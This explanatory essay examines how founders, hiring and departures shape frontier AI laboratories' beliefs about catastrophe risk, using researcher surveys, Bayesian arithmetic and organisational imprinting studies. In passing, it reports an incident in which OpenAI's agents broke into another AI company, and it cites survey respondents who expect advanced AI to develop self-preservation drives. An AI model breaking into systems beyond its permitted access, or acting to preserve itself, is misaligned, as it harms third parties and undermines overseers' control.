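# How founders, hiring and departures shape AI laboratories' beliefs about catastrophe risk

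## What does it mean for an AI laboratory to hold a belief about catastrophe?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The people who found, run and staff these companies disagree about catastrophe risk, which is the probability a person gives to AI causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some think AI is about as likely as not to end in human extinction, while others think the idea is hardly worth discussing. Opinion also seems to differ between companies. This could be because people change their minds as evidence arrives, or because companies attract, hire and lose different people, beginning with their founders.

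Five laboratories, all American-owned, figure in most of the public argument.

| Laboratory | Year founded | Founders | Owner today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Alphabet |
| Meta's AI laboratories | 2013, as Facebook AI Research | Mark Zuckerberg, with Yann LeCun as first director | Meta |
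| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | The OpenAI Foundation (which keeps control), Microsoft, staff and other investors |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Founders, staff and investors, among them Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven others | SpaceX |

The rows are less independent than they look. Musk appears in two of them, and Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI.

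### Whose belief?

Companies do not have beliefs in the way people do. A reporter who writes that a laboratory takes extinction seriously may mean any of several things, each of which can be true without the others: its chief executive has given a high probability of extinction, many of its staff would give one, the company has published a warning, or it acts as though the danger were real.

Leaders' personal estimates of the probability of doom get the most attention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30%, and LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, below 0.01%. It cautions that people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, and it gives no time frame for the individual figures. The thousandfold gap between Amodei and LeCun therefore suggests a real difference in attitude,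 but the figures are too loosely defined to compare precisely.

Estimates of catastrophe risk depend heavily on which outcomes count as catastrophes. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. On current trends, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause one. A bad enough cyberattack would meet this definition through financial losses alone, so a 10% estimate here does not mean the same thing as a 10% estimate of extinction.

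A laboratory's belief about catastrophe risk is the distribution of estimates among its leaders and staff. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but his estimate is only one point in that distribution. The spread of estimates matters as much as the average. If everyone at one hundred-person laboratory says 10%, while at another fifty people say 0% and fifty say 20%, the two averages are the same. But the second laboratory has fifty people who might resign over a reckless launch, working beside fifty who think the safety team is a waste of money.

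A company's official position is different, because somebody writes it for an audience. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it in good faith. Warnings to investors are even harder to interpret. A second-hand report in a Turkish newspaper, Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, says Anthropic plans to tell buyers of its shares about catastrophic or existential risks. Lawyers put warnings in such documents to protect the seller from lawsuits, and would probably do so whatever probability the executives had in mind. Official language can also understate what executives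 think. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives choose sober phrasing for the press and voice fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, though this is one man's account of private conversations.

A laboratory's conduct reveals little about how likely its leaders think catastrophe is, because building advanced AI is compatible with almost any estimate. Suppose an executive puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% if her laboratory builds advanced AI and 22% if it leaves the field to rivals, so she builds. An executive who puts the chance at one in ten thousand either way builds too. Their choices depend on the difference between two probabilities, and an observer can learn very little from them about the level of either. The net-positive belief is the belief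 that the world is better off if one's own laboratory builds advanced AI than if it abstains, and a person can hold it together with a very high estimate of catastrophe risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk, which is something close to the net-positive belief applied to his own job. Caution is no easier to interpret, since a company may hold back a model because its leaders fear extinction or because they fear a lawsuit.

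### Changing minds and changing staff

Individual updating occurs when a person revises a probability in response to evidence. Pariser (2026) gives a clear example in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*. At a conference in Berkeley, one laboratory leader said that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, had substantially increased his concern that laboratories would lose control.

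A composition effect is a change in a group's average belief that comes from people joining or leaving, with no one changing their mind. Imagine a team of ten, five of whom put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and five at 30%. The average is 17.5%. Three of the more worried members resign, and the company replaces them with three people who say 5%. The average falls to 10%. An outsider who saw only the two averages might conclude that the team's members had reconsidered the risk and lowered their estimates.

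The two processes also affect each other, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. If a researcher raises her estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 30% after an alarming experiment and then quits over it, the laboratory's average no longer includes her estimate and ends up about where it would have been if she had noticed nothing. To separate the two processes, an analyst needs answers from the same people at two dates, so that stayers can be compared with leavers and joiners.

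### How far shared evidence can settle a disagreement

It is tempting to think that disagreement about AI must be temporary, because everyone will eventually see the same evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a more awkward answer. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

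The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose two people start with probabilities of 5% and 30%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first person's odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 9.5%. The second person's odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%. The second person's odds are 8.1 times the first person's both before and after the evidence, because the rule doubles both, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 25 percentage points to nearly 37.

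Further evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the last, takes them along this path:

| Pieces of evidence | First person | Second person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% | 25 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 46.2% | 36.6 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 77.4% | 47.8 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 93.2% | 30.5 |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

After three pieces of evidence, the first person is roughly where the second began, and the gap between them in percentage points is wider than in any other row of the table. They come close to agreement only once the evidence is overwhelming. The table also assumes that every piece of evidence points the same way, but real evidence about AI is mixed. If an alarming incident doubles the odds and a quiet year of useful products halves them again, the two people are back at 5% and 30%. With a danger of this sort, the first overwhelming evidence may be the catastrophe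 itself.

LeCun's estimate of 0.01% is far below Amodei's 10%. If both referred to the same outcome and period, doubling the odds ten times would raise LeCun's estimate to about 9%, still just short of Amodei's original figure. The same change would raise Amodei's estimate above 99%.

This assumes that both people agree on the likelihood ratio, and often they will not. If the worried person thinks an incident is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, while the sceptic thinks it is an ordinary software fault, equally likely in either, only the worried person's odds change. The ratio of their odds then doubles from 8 to 16. But people who respect each other may also treat a colleague's estimate as evidence, which brings their estimates closer together.

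A version of the result holds for whole laboratories if we average the log odds of each laboratory's staff. Evidence that everyone sees and interprets alike adds the same amount to each person's log odds, so it cannot change the difference between two laboratories' averages. (This fails for plain averages of probabilities, as the table shows.) If the difference in average log odds changes, then people in the two laboratories have seen different evidence or interpreted it differently, or the staff have changed. Different evidence is quite plausible, because each laboratory's employees work with models that outsiders have not yet seen.

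### What the surveys measure

The longest-running measurements come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one of several versions of the extinction question, they asked how likely respondents thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question sets no time limit and combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers do not give a probability for extinction alone.

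AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 10% replied (2,052), and the group kept 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers in total, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

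The median therefore doubled in a little over a year. Researchers may have grown more worried, but AI Impacts did not follow a fixed panel, and many newcomers join the field each year, so some of the rise could come from a change in who was surveyed. The estimates also vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The odds at the 75th percentile are 33 times those at the 25th, so a researcher at 1% would have to double their odds about five times to reach 25%.

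The estimates also don't clearly indicate what respondents think should be done. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than now, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the question's framing favours high-risk answers. Who responds can also skew the results, although Grace and colleagues did check for participation bias, the chance that people with strong views reply more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the researchers. The organisers had changed the wording a little and more than two years had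 passed, but much of the difference probably reflects who chooses to attend an evening on AI and extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience or a published paper, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than giving probabilities. The statements included "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

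The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks are overstated and that AI could reliably be switched off, and they wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. When asked whether the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so they disagree mostly about how concerned to be.

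Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism. About 63% of respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", which is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people read about what worries them. The safety group had at most ten people, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

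Field also tested whether arguments change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a news article that did not discuss extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field could not establish that any text had an effect. Field interprets this as a sign of robust worldviews and perhaps defensiveness. Another explanation follows from Bayes' rule. Worried experts would write warnings whether or not the danger was real, so one more warning has a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change a reasonable reader's opinion. The experiment is a poor guide to how a serious accident would change the same people's opinions.

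Neither survey gives a figure for OpenAI, Anthropic or any other individual laboratory. AI Impacts treats conference authors as one population, and Field divides respondents by profession, not by employer. AI Impacts also acknowledges that its sample probably has too few frontier-company researchers, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew addresses from. Interviews do not provide these figures either. The nonprofit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former staff of three laboratories, but it found them through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania notes, included too many safety-team members. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic. A proper comparison would require asking a random sample of staff at each laboratory the same question about a stated outcome and period, then asking the same people again a year later, including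 those who had left.

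## Do founders' ideas outlast the founding of ordinary companies?

Nobody has run such a survey at the AI laboratories, but sociologists have spent sixty years studying how long founders' ideas last in ordinary companies. The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations take on features of the period in which they are founded and keep them long after it ends. Later researchers called this imprinting.

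Marquis and Tilcsik defined imprinting in 2013 as a process with three parts. An organization first goes through a sensitive period, usually its founding, when outside influences can easily shape it. During that period it takes on features that reflect its surroundings. Those features persist even after the surroundings change. The third part is the hardest to establish. If a company starts out frugal and is still frugal thirty years later, the cause could be imprinting, or frugality could have been profitable throughout.

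Founder imprinting is the effect that founders' ideas and choices still have on an organization after the conditions of its founding have changed. If this effect is strong, a laboratory's attitude to catastrophe risk today could depend more on what its few founders thought when they started it than on anything its staff have learned since.

### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study that Baron, Burton and Hannan began in 1994 and described in *The Road Taken* (1996). They listed 676 Silicon Valley technology companies that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. They approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Interviewers spent about an hour with a founder of each company and asked whether he or she had started it with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". About two-thirds could describe one. One founder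 had taken his model from Hewlett-Packard, where Bill Hewlett still flipped hamburgers at the company picnic. Another thought that models caused start-ups to fail.

The founders answered in their own words, and the researchers later found from the transcripts that the blueprints differed in three ways: why employees would stay, whom the company should hire, and how it should control their work. The researchers' final classification scheme allowed 36 combinations, but most of the answers that fitted any pattern fell into five.

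The project later grew, and Hannan, Baron and colleagues had full interviews for 156 companies in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006). They compared the founder's original blueprint with that of the chief executive at the time of the study, who in some companies was still the founder. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Founder's type | Why people stay | Whom to hire | How to control work | Companies | Chief executive had the same type |
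|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Pressure from peers | 49 | 25 (51%) |
| Commitment | Love of the company | People who fit in | Pressure from peers | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 (63%) |
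| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for the task | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| None of these | – | – | – | 70 | 48 (69%) |

The two blueprints matched in 94 companies, or 60%. That overstates the founders' influence, because about 30% would have matched even if the chief executives' answers had nothing to do with the founders', mostly because so many people in both groups had no clear type. The founders' ideas therefore persisted at about twice the rate expected by chance, but within ten years a large minority of companies had a different blueprint.

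It is hard to say which types were least stable. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, a companion paper on the first 100 companies, reports that the star and commitment models were less stable than engineering and a fourth type, "factory", built on pay and close supervision. In the larger sample, star is the least stable of the five types, but commitment is the most stable. The researchers had tightened their definitions by then. They first counted any founder who spoke of love as a commitment founder, but later required all three answers to fit. The group also has only eleven companies, so a difference of one company moves the figure by nine percentage points.

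The direction of change, toward bureaucracy, is clearer. The number of bureaucracies rose from 8 to 26, and half of the 24 engineering companies that changed became bureaucracies. None of the companies in the other four types moved to the commitment model. One reason, Hannan said in a summary by Rigoglioso (2007) for Stanford's business school, is that formal controls work better as a company grows, although moving to them is dangerous. Investors sometimes pushed for the switch too, especially when money was short.

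### When founders give up the top job

Much of the persistence in the table may come from founders who stayed in charge and kept their own opinions. Sixty of the 156 companies had brought in a chief executive from outside. The blueprint had changed in 42 of those 60 (70%), about twice the rate among the other 96, where it had changed in 33 (34%). (These figures add up to 75 changes, while the table implies 62, probably because a founder and a chief executive can both lack a clear type and still disagree.) Some boards presumably hired outsiders because they already wanted a change, so the outsiders may not have caused all of it.

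A different result from Hannan and colleagues is better evidence that founders' ideas can last in the organization itself. They report that a founder's original blueprint strongly predicted how heavily the company relied on administrators at the time of the study, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not predict it at all. The researchers cite this to answer the worry that founders had misremembered their original plans to fit the present company. If they had, the chief executives' answers should have been better predictors. The result also suggests that companies kept following the founder's plan when the current chief executive had a different one, though a recently arrived chief executive may not have had time to reorganize.

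The team then followed the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 companies in this part of the analysis, 28 failed, meaning they closed down, vanished without trace or sold out on poor terms. The table shows the estimated effects, relative to companies that kept both their blueprint and their leadership.

| What had changed | Risk of failure in any month | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|
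| Blueprint only | 3.3 times as high | 5% lower |
| Outsider as chief executive only | 0.9 times as high (not significant) | 1% lower (not significant) |
| Both | 3.1 times as high | 3% lower |

Neither kind of change clearly affected a company's chance of going public. The figures for market value come from the 42 companies that went public after joining the study. Hannan and colleagues calculate that a steady 5% monthly difference would, after three years, leave a company that kept its blueprint worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical company that changed its blueprint.

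These estimates are much less precise than they look. The paper's statistics imply that the data are compatible with anything from a 1.2-fold to a ninefold rise in the risk of failure after a change of blueprint. Only 18 companies hired an outsider and kept their blueprint. Their plausible range runs from less than a fifth of the normal risk to more than four times it, so the study doesn't show that replacing a founder is harmless. In the study, a founder's departure from the chief executive's job did no detectable damage by itself.

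It is also unclear whether changing the blueprint caused the failures. Hannan told Rigoglioso that companies often change how they manage staff to cut costs, and a company that needs to cut costs is already more likely to fail. The team adjusted for revenue, but about a third of the monthly records had no revenue figure, and the team entered zero for those. But investors valued the companies that changed and those that didn't about equally on their first day of trading, which they probably wouldn't have done if the companies that changed were visibly weaker. I think the most anyone can claim here is a real effect of uncertain size.

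### How an idea persists

The Stanford figures show that blueprints often last, but not how. A single company with a good archive is more useful for explaining that. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker 2025, *Administrative Science Quarterly*) follows the German optics firm Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Its founder, Carl Zeiss, wanted to make microscopes with extreme precision and to design them by calculation, while other makers used trial and error. He could not work out the calculations himself, and Ernst Abbe, a physicist he recruited, did not get the method to work until 1872.

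Zeiss began passing on his standards with his first hires. In 1847 he took on August Löber, who cared about precision as much as he did. Löber taught the firm's optical workers, either directly or through people he had taught. An early employee can have this much influence because he trains the people who train everyone else. Zeiss also drove out people who did not share his standards. Around 1885, on one of his daily rounds, he found a worker's microscope stands carelessly made and smashed them on an anvil with a hammer, and the worker left the firm.

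Abbe then established routines as the firm grew. He divided the work into calculation, technical drawing and measurement, and gave each its own specialists and later its own offices. The head of a calculation office will look for staff who can calculate. Later managers added more of these offices, going from three in 1919 to five by 1943, without having to reconsider whether science should guide design.

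Abbe then made the idea legally binding. In 1891 he transferred ownership of the firm to a foundation, and he wrote 122 paragraphs of statutes to govern it. They required at least one member of the management board to be a scientific expert and barred the firm from industries where science and technology were not closely linked. A successor who disagreed with Abbe would have had to break the rules or get them changed.

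People who never met a founder can learn the founder's ideas through stories. A 1952 book on Zeiss retold the story of the hammer more than sixty years after it happened, and any apprentice who heard it would have understood what the firm expected of him. Bryant (2014) makes a theoretical argument that founding teams naturally build up a shared memory of their past, which they can partly manage. Bryant thinks managing this memory well could help a company adapt, so stories may not always hinder change.

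Finally, founders can pass on their ideas through the people they promote. Abbe questioned one young employee, Max Fischer, for two hours a day over two years about every piece of business he handled. Abbe stopped when he was convinced that Fischer would do things his way, and Fischer later became one of the firm's leaders. Abbe's successor, Siegfried Czapski, had also been his pupil, and told the workers in 1903 that they were obliged to act as Abbe had written, whether they liked it or not.

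The Second World War led to Zeiss being split in two. The firm lost its patent documents and technical drawings, and the American army moved 77 of its most important staff west, where they started a second Zeiss firm. East Germany suspended the statutes in 1948. Yet managers on both sides rebuilt the calculation and measurement units. Four decades after the split, the two firms' patents were spread across fields of technology in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.93), though one firm sold in a market and the other answered to state planners.

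This meets the third part of the definition far better than the Stanford study does, because the surroundings had changed. But two firms that start with the same lens experts will probably go on patenting lenses whatever they think of Abbe. Becker also chose Zeiss because its persistence was extreme, so the case shows how imprinting can work but is little evidence of how often it does. And Abbe arrived twenty years after the founding, so a latecomer can shape an organization as deeply as a founder if he arrives when it is changing.

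An idea can also change while it persists. *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) examines a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The founding idea survived, but its purpose and form changed, and people won acceptance for new practices by linking them to the original idea. Anyone who judged the venture only by its language would have overestimated how much had stayed the same.

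### What carries over to AI laboratories

The Stanford study's percentages can't be applied elsewhere. Every company in the study had survived long enough to join it, which probably makes founders' ideas look more durable than they are. If half of a hundred start-ups change their blueprint, and 30% of those fail early compared with 10% of the rest, a researcher who arrives later will find 35 companies that changed and 45 that did not. The researcher would conclude that 56% kept their founder's ideas, when the true figure was 50%. The wider literature has no firmer number. *What's Past Is Prologue*, a review of 119 imprinting studies, describes the theory and evidence as fragmented.

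The Stanford researchers recorded what a founder and a chief executive thought about managing people, which differs from what a laboratory's staff believe about risk. They did not ask the rest of the staff, so their results can't show whether a founder's opinion spreads through a workforce. Opinions about management also seldom meet decisive evidence. A founder can believe for forty years that people work best when left alone, whereas each new AI model gives a laboratory's staff fresh evidence about how dangerous the technology is. Founders' views of catastrophe risk could therefore fade faster than their views of management, or the founders could change their own minds.

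The mechanisms do seem to carry over to AI laboratories, since none of them depends on what the idea is about. Founders can use them whether they fear that AI could kill everyone or find that idea silly. Those who fear it can hire and promote people who agree, require a safety review before each launch, write the concern into the company's charter, and retell their reasons for founding the company, as people who leave one laboratory to start another may do.

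Hiring and promotion help preserve founders' beliefs among the staff, while routines and legal rules mainly preserve what the company does. Abbe's statutes could put a scientist on the board but not make him agree with Abbe. Similarly, a laboratory could keep its safety reviews for years after most of its staff had stopped worrying about extinction, or lose its safety board while the staff still worried about it.

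If a laboratory's outlook seems not to have changed, a simpler explanation is that the same person is still in charge. Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic and Sam Altman still runs OpenAI. While they do, it is hard to tell whether the organization has absorbed a belief or only its chief executive holds it.

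## Do hiring and departures make an organization's members more alike?

Carl Zeiss hired people who shared his standards and drove out those who did not. In 1987 the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations sort people in much the same way even when nobody intends it. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote his central claim that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Schneider thought a firm's character came from the people who worked there, whereas other psychologists had attributed it to the firm's structure or technology.

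Schneider's theory, called attraction-selection-attrition, has three steps. People apply to organizations whose members seem similar to themselves, the organization hires the applicants who most resemble its existing staff, and newcomers who turn out not to fit leave. As these steps repeat, the members of each organization grow more alike, and organizations that began with different people grow further apart. Schneider expected this to harm organizations eventually, because people who think alike are slow to notice that the world has changed.

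The theory describes a composition effect, in which the membership changes but nobody has to change their mind. A laboratory whose founders feared extinction would attract applicants who shared the fear, hire them, and lose the people who found it silly. Schneider meant the theory to cover attitudes and values as well as personality, but most tests have measured personality or background, and none of those described here measured beliefs about catastrophe risk.

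### Are colleagues alike?

The largest early test was *Personality and organizations* (1998), by Schneider himself, Smith and colleagues. It compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations using the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, a popular personality test that many psychologists distrust. Managers' personalities differed between organizations. According to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European replication, the organization accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. Most of the variation was therefore among managers within the same organization.

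The replication covered 2,745 managers in 165 organizations across 30 European countries. It again found differences between organizations, but agreement within them was low, at 10–39%, compared with 56–68% within countries. This fits poorly with the theory that hiring and departures make members more alike, since countries do not form their populations through hiring and resignations.

We also learn little about how alike an organization's members are by comparing its average with another organization's. If the average estimate of catastrophe risk is 5% at one laboratory and 20% at another, both could still employ some people whose estimate is 1% and others whose estimate is 50%. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, make this objection to most earlier tests, and add that a survey taken at one date cannot show that members are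 becoming more alike.

An organization's members may also be alike because they share an occupation. Accountants at one firm, for example, may resemble accountants everywhere. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people in five organizations and found effects of both employer and occupation. According to the European replication, the effect of occupation was larger. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 staff in eight organizations and eight occupations and found similarity within both. Beliefs about AI could easily follow the same pattern. In Field's survey, safety researchers were far less likely than industry staff to call the risks overstated, so one laboratory could look more worried than another simply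 because it employs more safety researchers.

Occupation may explain why people seem to apply to organizations that suit them. In *ASA theory*, Billsberry (2004) compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff and senior managers, and of other people looking for similar work. After accounting for the type of work people wanted, he found no evidence that applicants preferred companies that shared their values.

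Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, tried to remove occupation as a factor in the choice of employer. They gave 211 students a personality test and showed them videos of job interviews with two imaginary employers. One employer rewarded individual performance, while the other rewarded everyone for the company's success. The students then had to accept a job offer from one of them. Those who chose the individualistic employer scored slightly higher on need for achievement (56.1 against 53.9), but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The two groups were equally keen on friendly company. A formula using all fourteen measured needs predicted 60% of the choices correctly, a result that could have been chance.

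Neither result rules out stronger attraction at AI laboratories. Applicants to a water company probably have little idea what its managers value, and most of the students had never held a full-time job. The leaders of some AI laboratories talk publicly about extinction, so applicants have more information about those leaders' beliefs.

### Do the misfits leave?

Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991), in *Some Differences Make a Difference*, followed 939 executives in the top management teams of 93 American banking companies from 1985 to 1988. They recorded each executive's age, length of service, education, military service and experience outside finance. Executives at the same bank were more alike in these traits than chance would produce. Most of the traits were settled before the executive joined the team, so colleagues could not have influenced them.

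Teams whose members had more varied backgrounds also lost more people. After adjusting for average age, differences in background explained 22% of the variation in turnover between teams. Some of that is chance, because seven random measures would explain about 8% in a sample of 93 teams. How much a person differed from their teammates explained only 4% of the variation in who left.

The gap between 22% and 4% is partly statistical, since one person's decision to quit is harder to predict than a team's average. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a mixed team may be unpleasant for everyone, including the majority. If so, disagreement would raise turnover without making the team's members much more alike, because people on both sides would leave.

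The evidence on selection was mixed too. Teams that recruited more of their new members from inside the firm were more alike in several respects, including age, military service and experience outside finance, although the correlations were weak (−0.20 to −0.30). Yet executives who resembled their superiors were no more likely to be promoted. Only 5% of the junior executives were promoted during the study, so it could easily have missed a bias toward promoting similar people.

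Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, found no evidence that departures made employees more alike. An oil company had given a personality test to 529 managers and professionals whom it hired between 1964 and 1966. Fifteen years later, 174 still worked there. If people who fit poorly leave, those who stayed should have had different average scores from those who left, or at least a narrower spread, but they had neither. Bretz and Dreher calculate that their sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained only 1% of the variation.

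Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, tested 87 managers of bookshops belonging to one American chain. Long-serving managers varied less than new ones on three of the four personality scales, as Schneider would predict, but more on the fourth, extraversion. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Denton compared 15 districts of the chain, districts with longer-serving managers were significantly more alike on one scale and significantly less alike on extraversion, but with so few districts, this could well be noise.

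Unlike the earlier researchers, Oh and colleagues followed organizations over time, tracking employees of three South Korean companies. Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes these as a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical company. The employees became more alike, especially in extraversion. Selection contributed most to this, while attraction contributed most to the differences between the companies. The study covered only three companies in one country, but it is the most direct support for Schneider's prediction, and it suggests that departures matter less than hiring.

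People can also become more alike because work changes them, which Schneider's theory leaves out. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used a German survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2005 and 2017. It found that similar people entered similar occupations, that people unlike others in their occupation tended to leave it, and that those who stayed in similar occupations grew more similar. The study tracked occupations rather than employers, so a nurse who moved to another hospital counted as having stayed.

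The resulting similarity was slight. Rossetti and colleagues measured the distance between two people's personalities on a scale from 0 to 90. In the 2005–2009 data, the average distance was 23.4 between any two people and 22.8 between two people in the same occupation, a difference of under 3%.

Together, the tests suggest that organizations sort people weakly, and that the evidence for hiring is better than the evidence for departures. Estimates of catastrophe risk may sort people more strongly than personality does. Someone who thinks her employer might help to kill everyone has an obvious reason to resign, while an introvert can work happily among extraverts. Bretz and Dreher concluded that researchers should look at attitudes and values instead of personality. But opinions are also easier to change than personalities, which strengthens the competing explanation that people's views change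 after they join.

### What happens when dissenters leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two choices open to dissatisfied members of an organization: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and arguing for change. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with it. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest.

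A laboratory could lose its critics in the same way. If the researchers most worried about safety resign, fewer people remain to argue for delaying a launch. But a credible threat to resign also makes criticism more effective, because managers have a reason to listen to someone they might lose. Hirschman thought that officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but would not resign had lost much of their influence, because colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

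Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when an organization's product affects everyone. A customer who stops using a railway no longer suffers from its delays, but a researcher who resigns from an AI laboratory will still die if its systems kill everyone. She therefore has a reason to stay while she thinks she can influence what the laboratory builds, and that reason gets stronger the more likely she thinks a catastrophe is. The most worried people may therefore not leave first. They may also resign and keep arguing from outside, as some who left OpenAI in 2024 did.

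Sceptics can also be the ones who leave, which makes the group more alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, that groups can become more extreme after evidence goes against them, because the doubters leave first. He drew on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group near Chicago that expected a flood to destroy much of the world in December 1954. They reported that when the flood did not come, some members gave up their belief, while others became more committed and began looking for converts.

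Suppose such a group has ten members, five of them 90% sure of the prophecy and five 50% sure, so the average is 70%. When the prophecy fails, everyone becomes 5 percentage points less sure, which is the right direction but far too small a change. The five doubters then leave, which raises the group's average to 85% when the failed prophecy should have lowered it.

Festinger instead described people who changed their minds. He thought that those who had given up jobs and possessions for a belief would strengthen it to avoid feeling foolish. The historical case is also much weaker than its fame suggests. Thomas Kelly, who studied newly opened archives, argued in 2025 that the group's leader had soon recanted, that the group fell apart, and that the researchers had interfered in the events they described. The arithmetic does not depend on the case, but showing that real groups behave this way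 requires better evidence.

### One hundred staff

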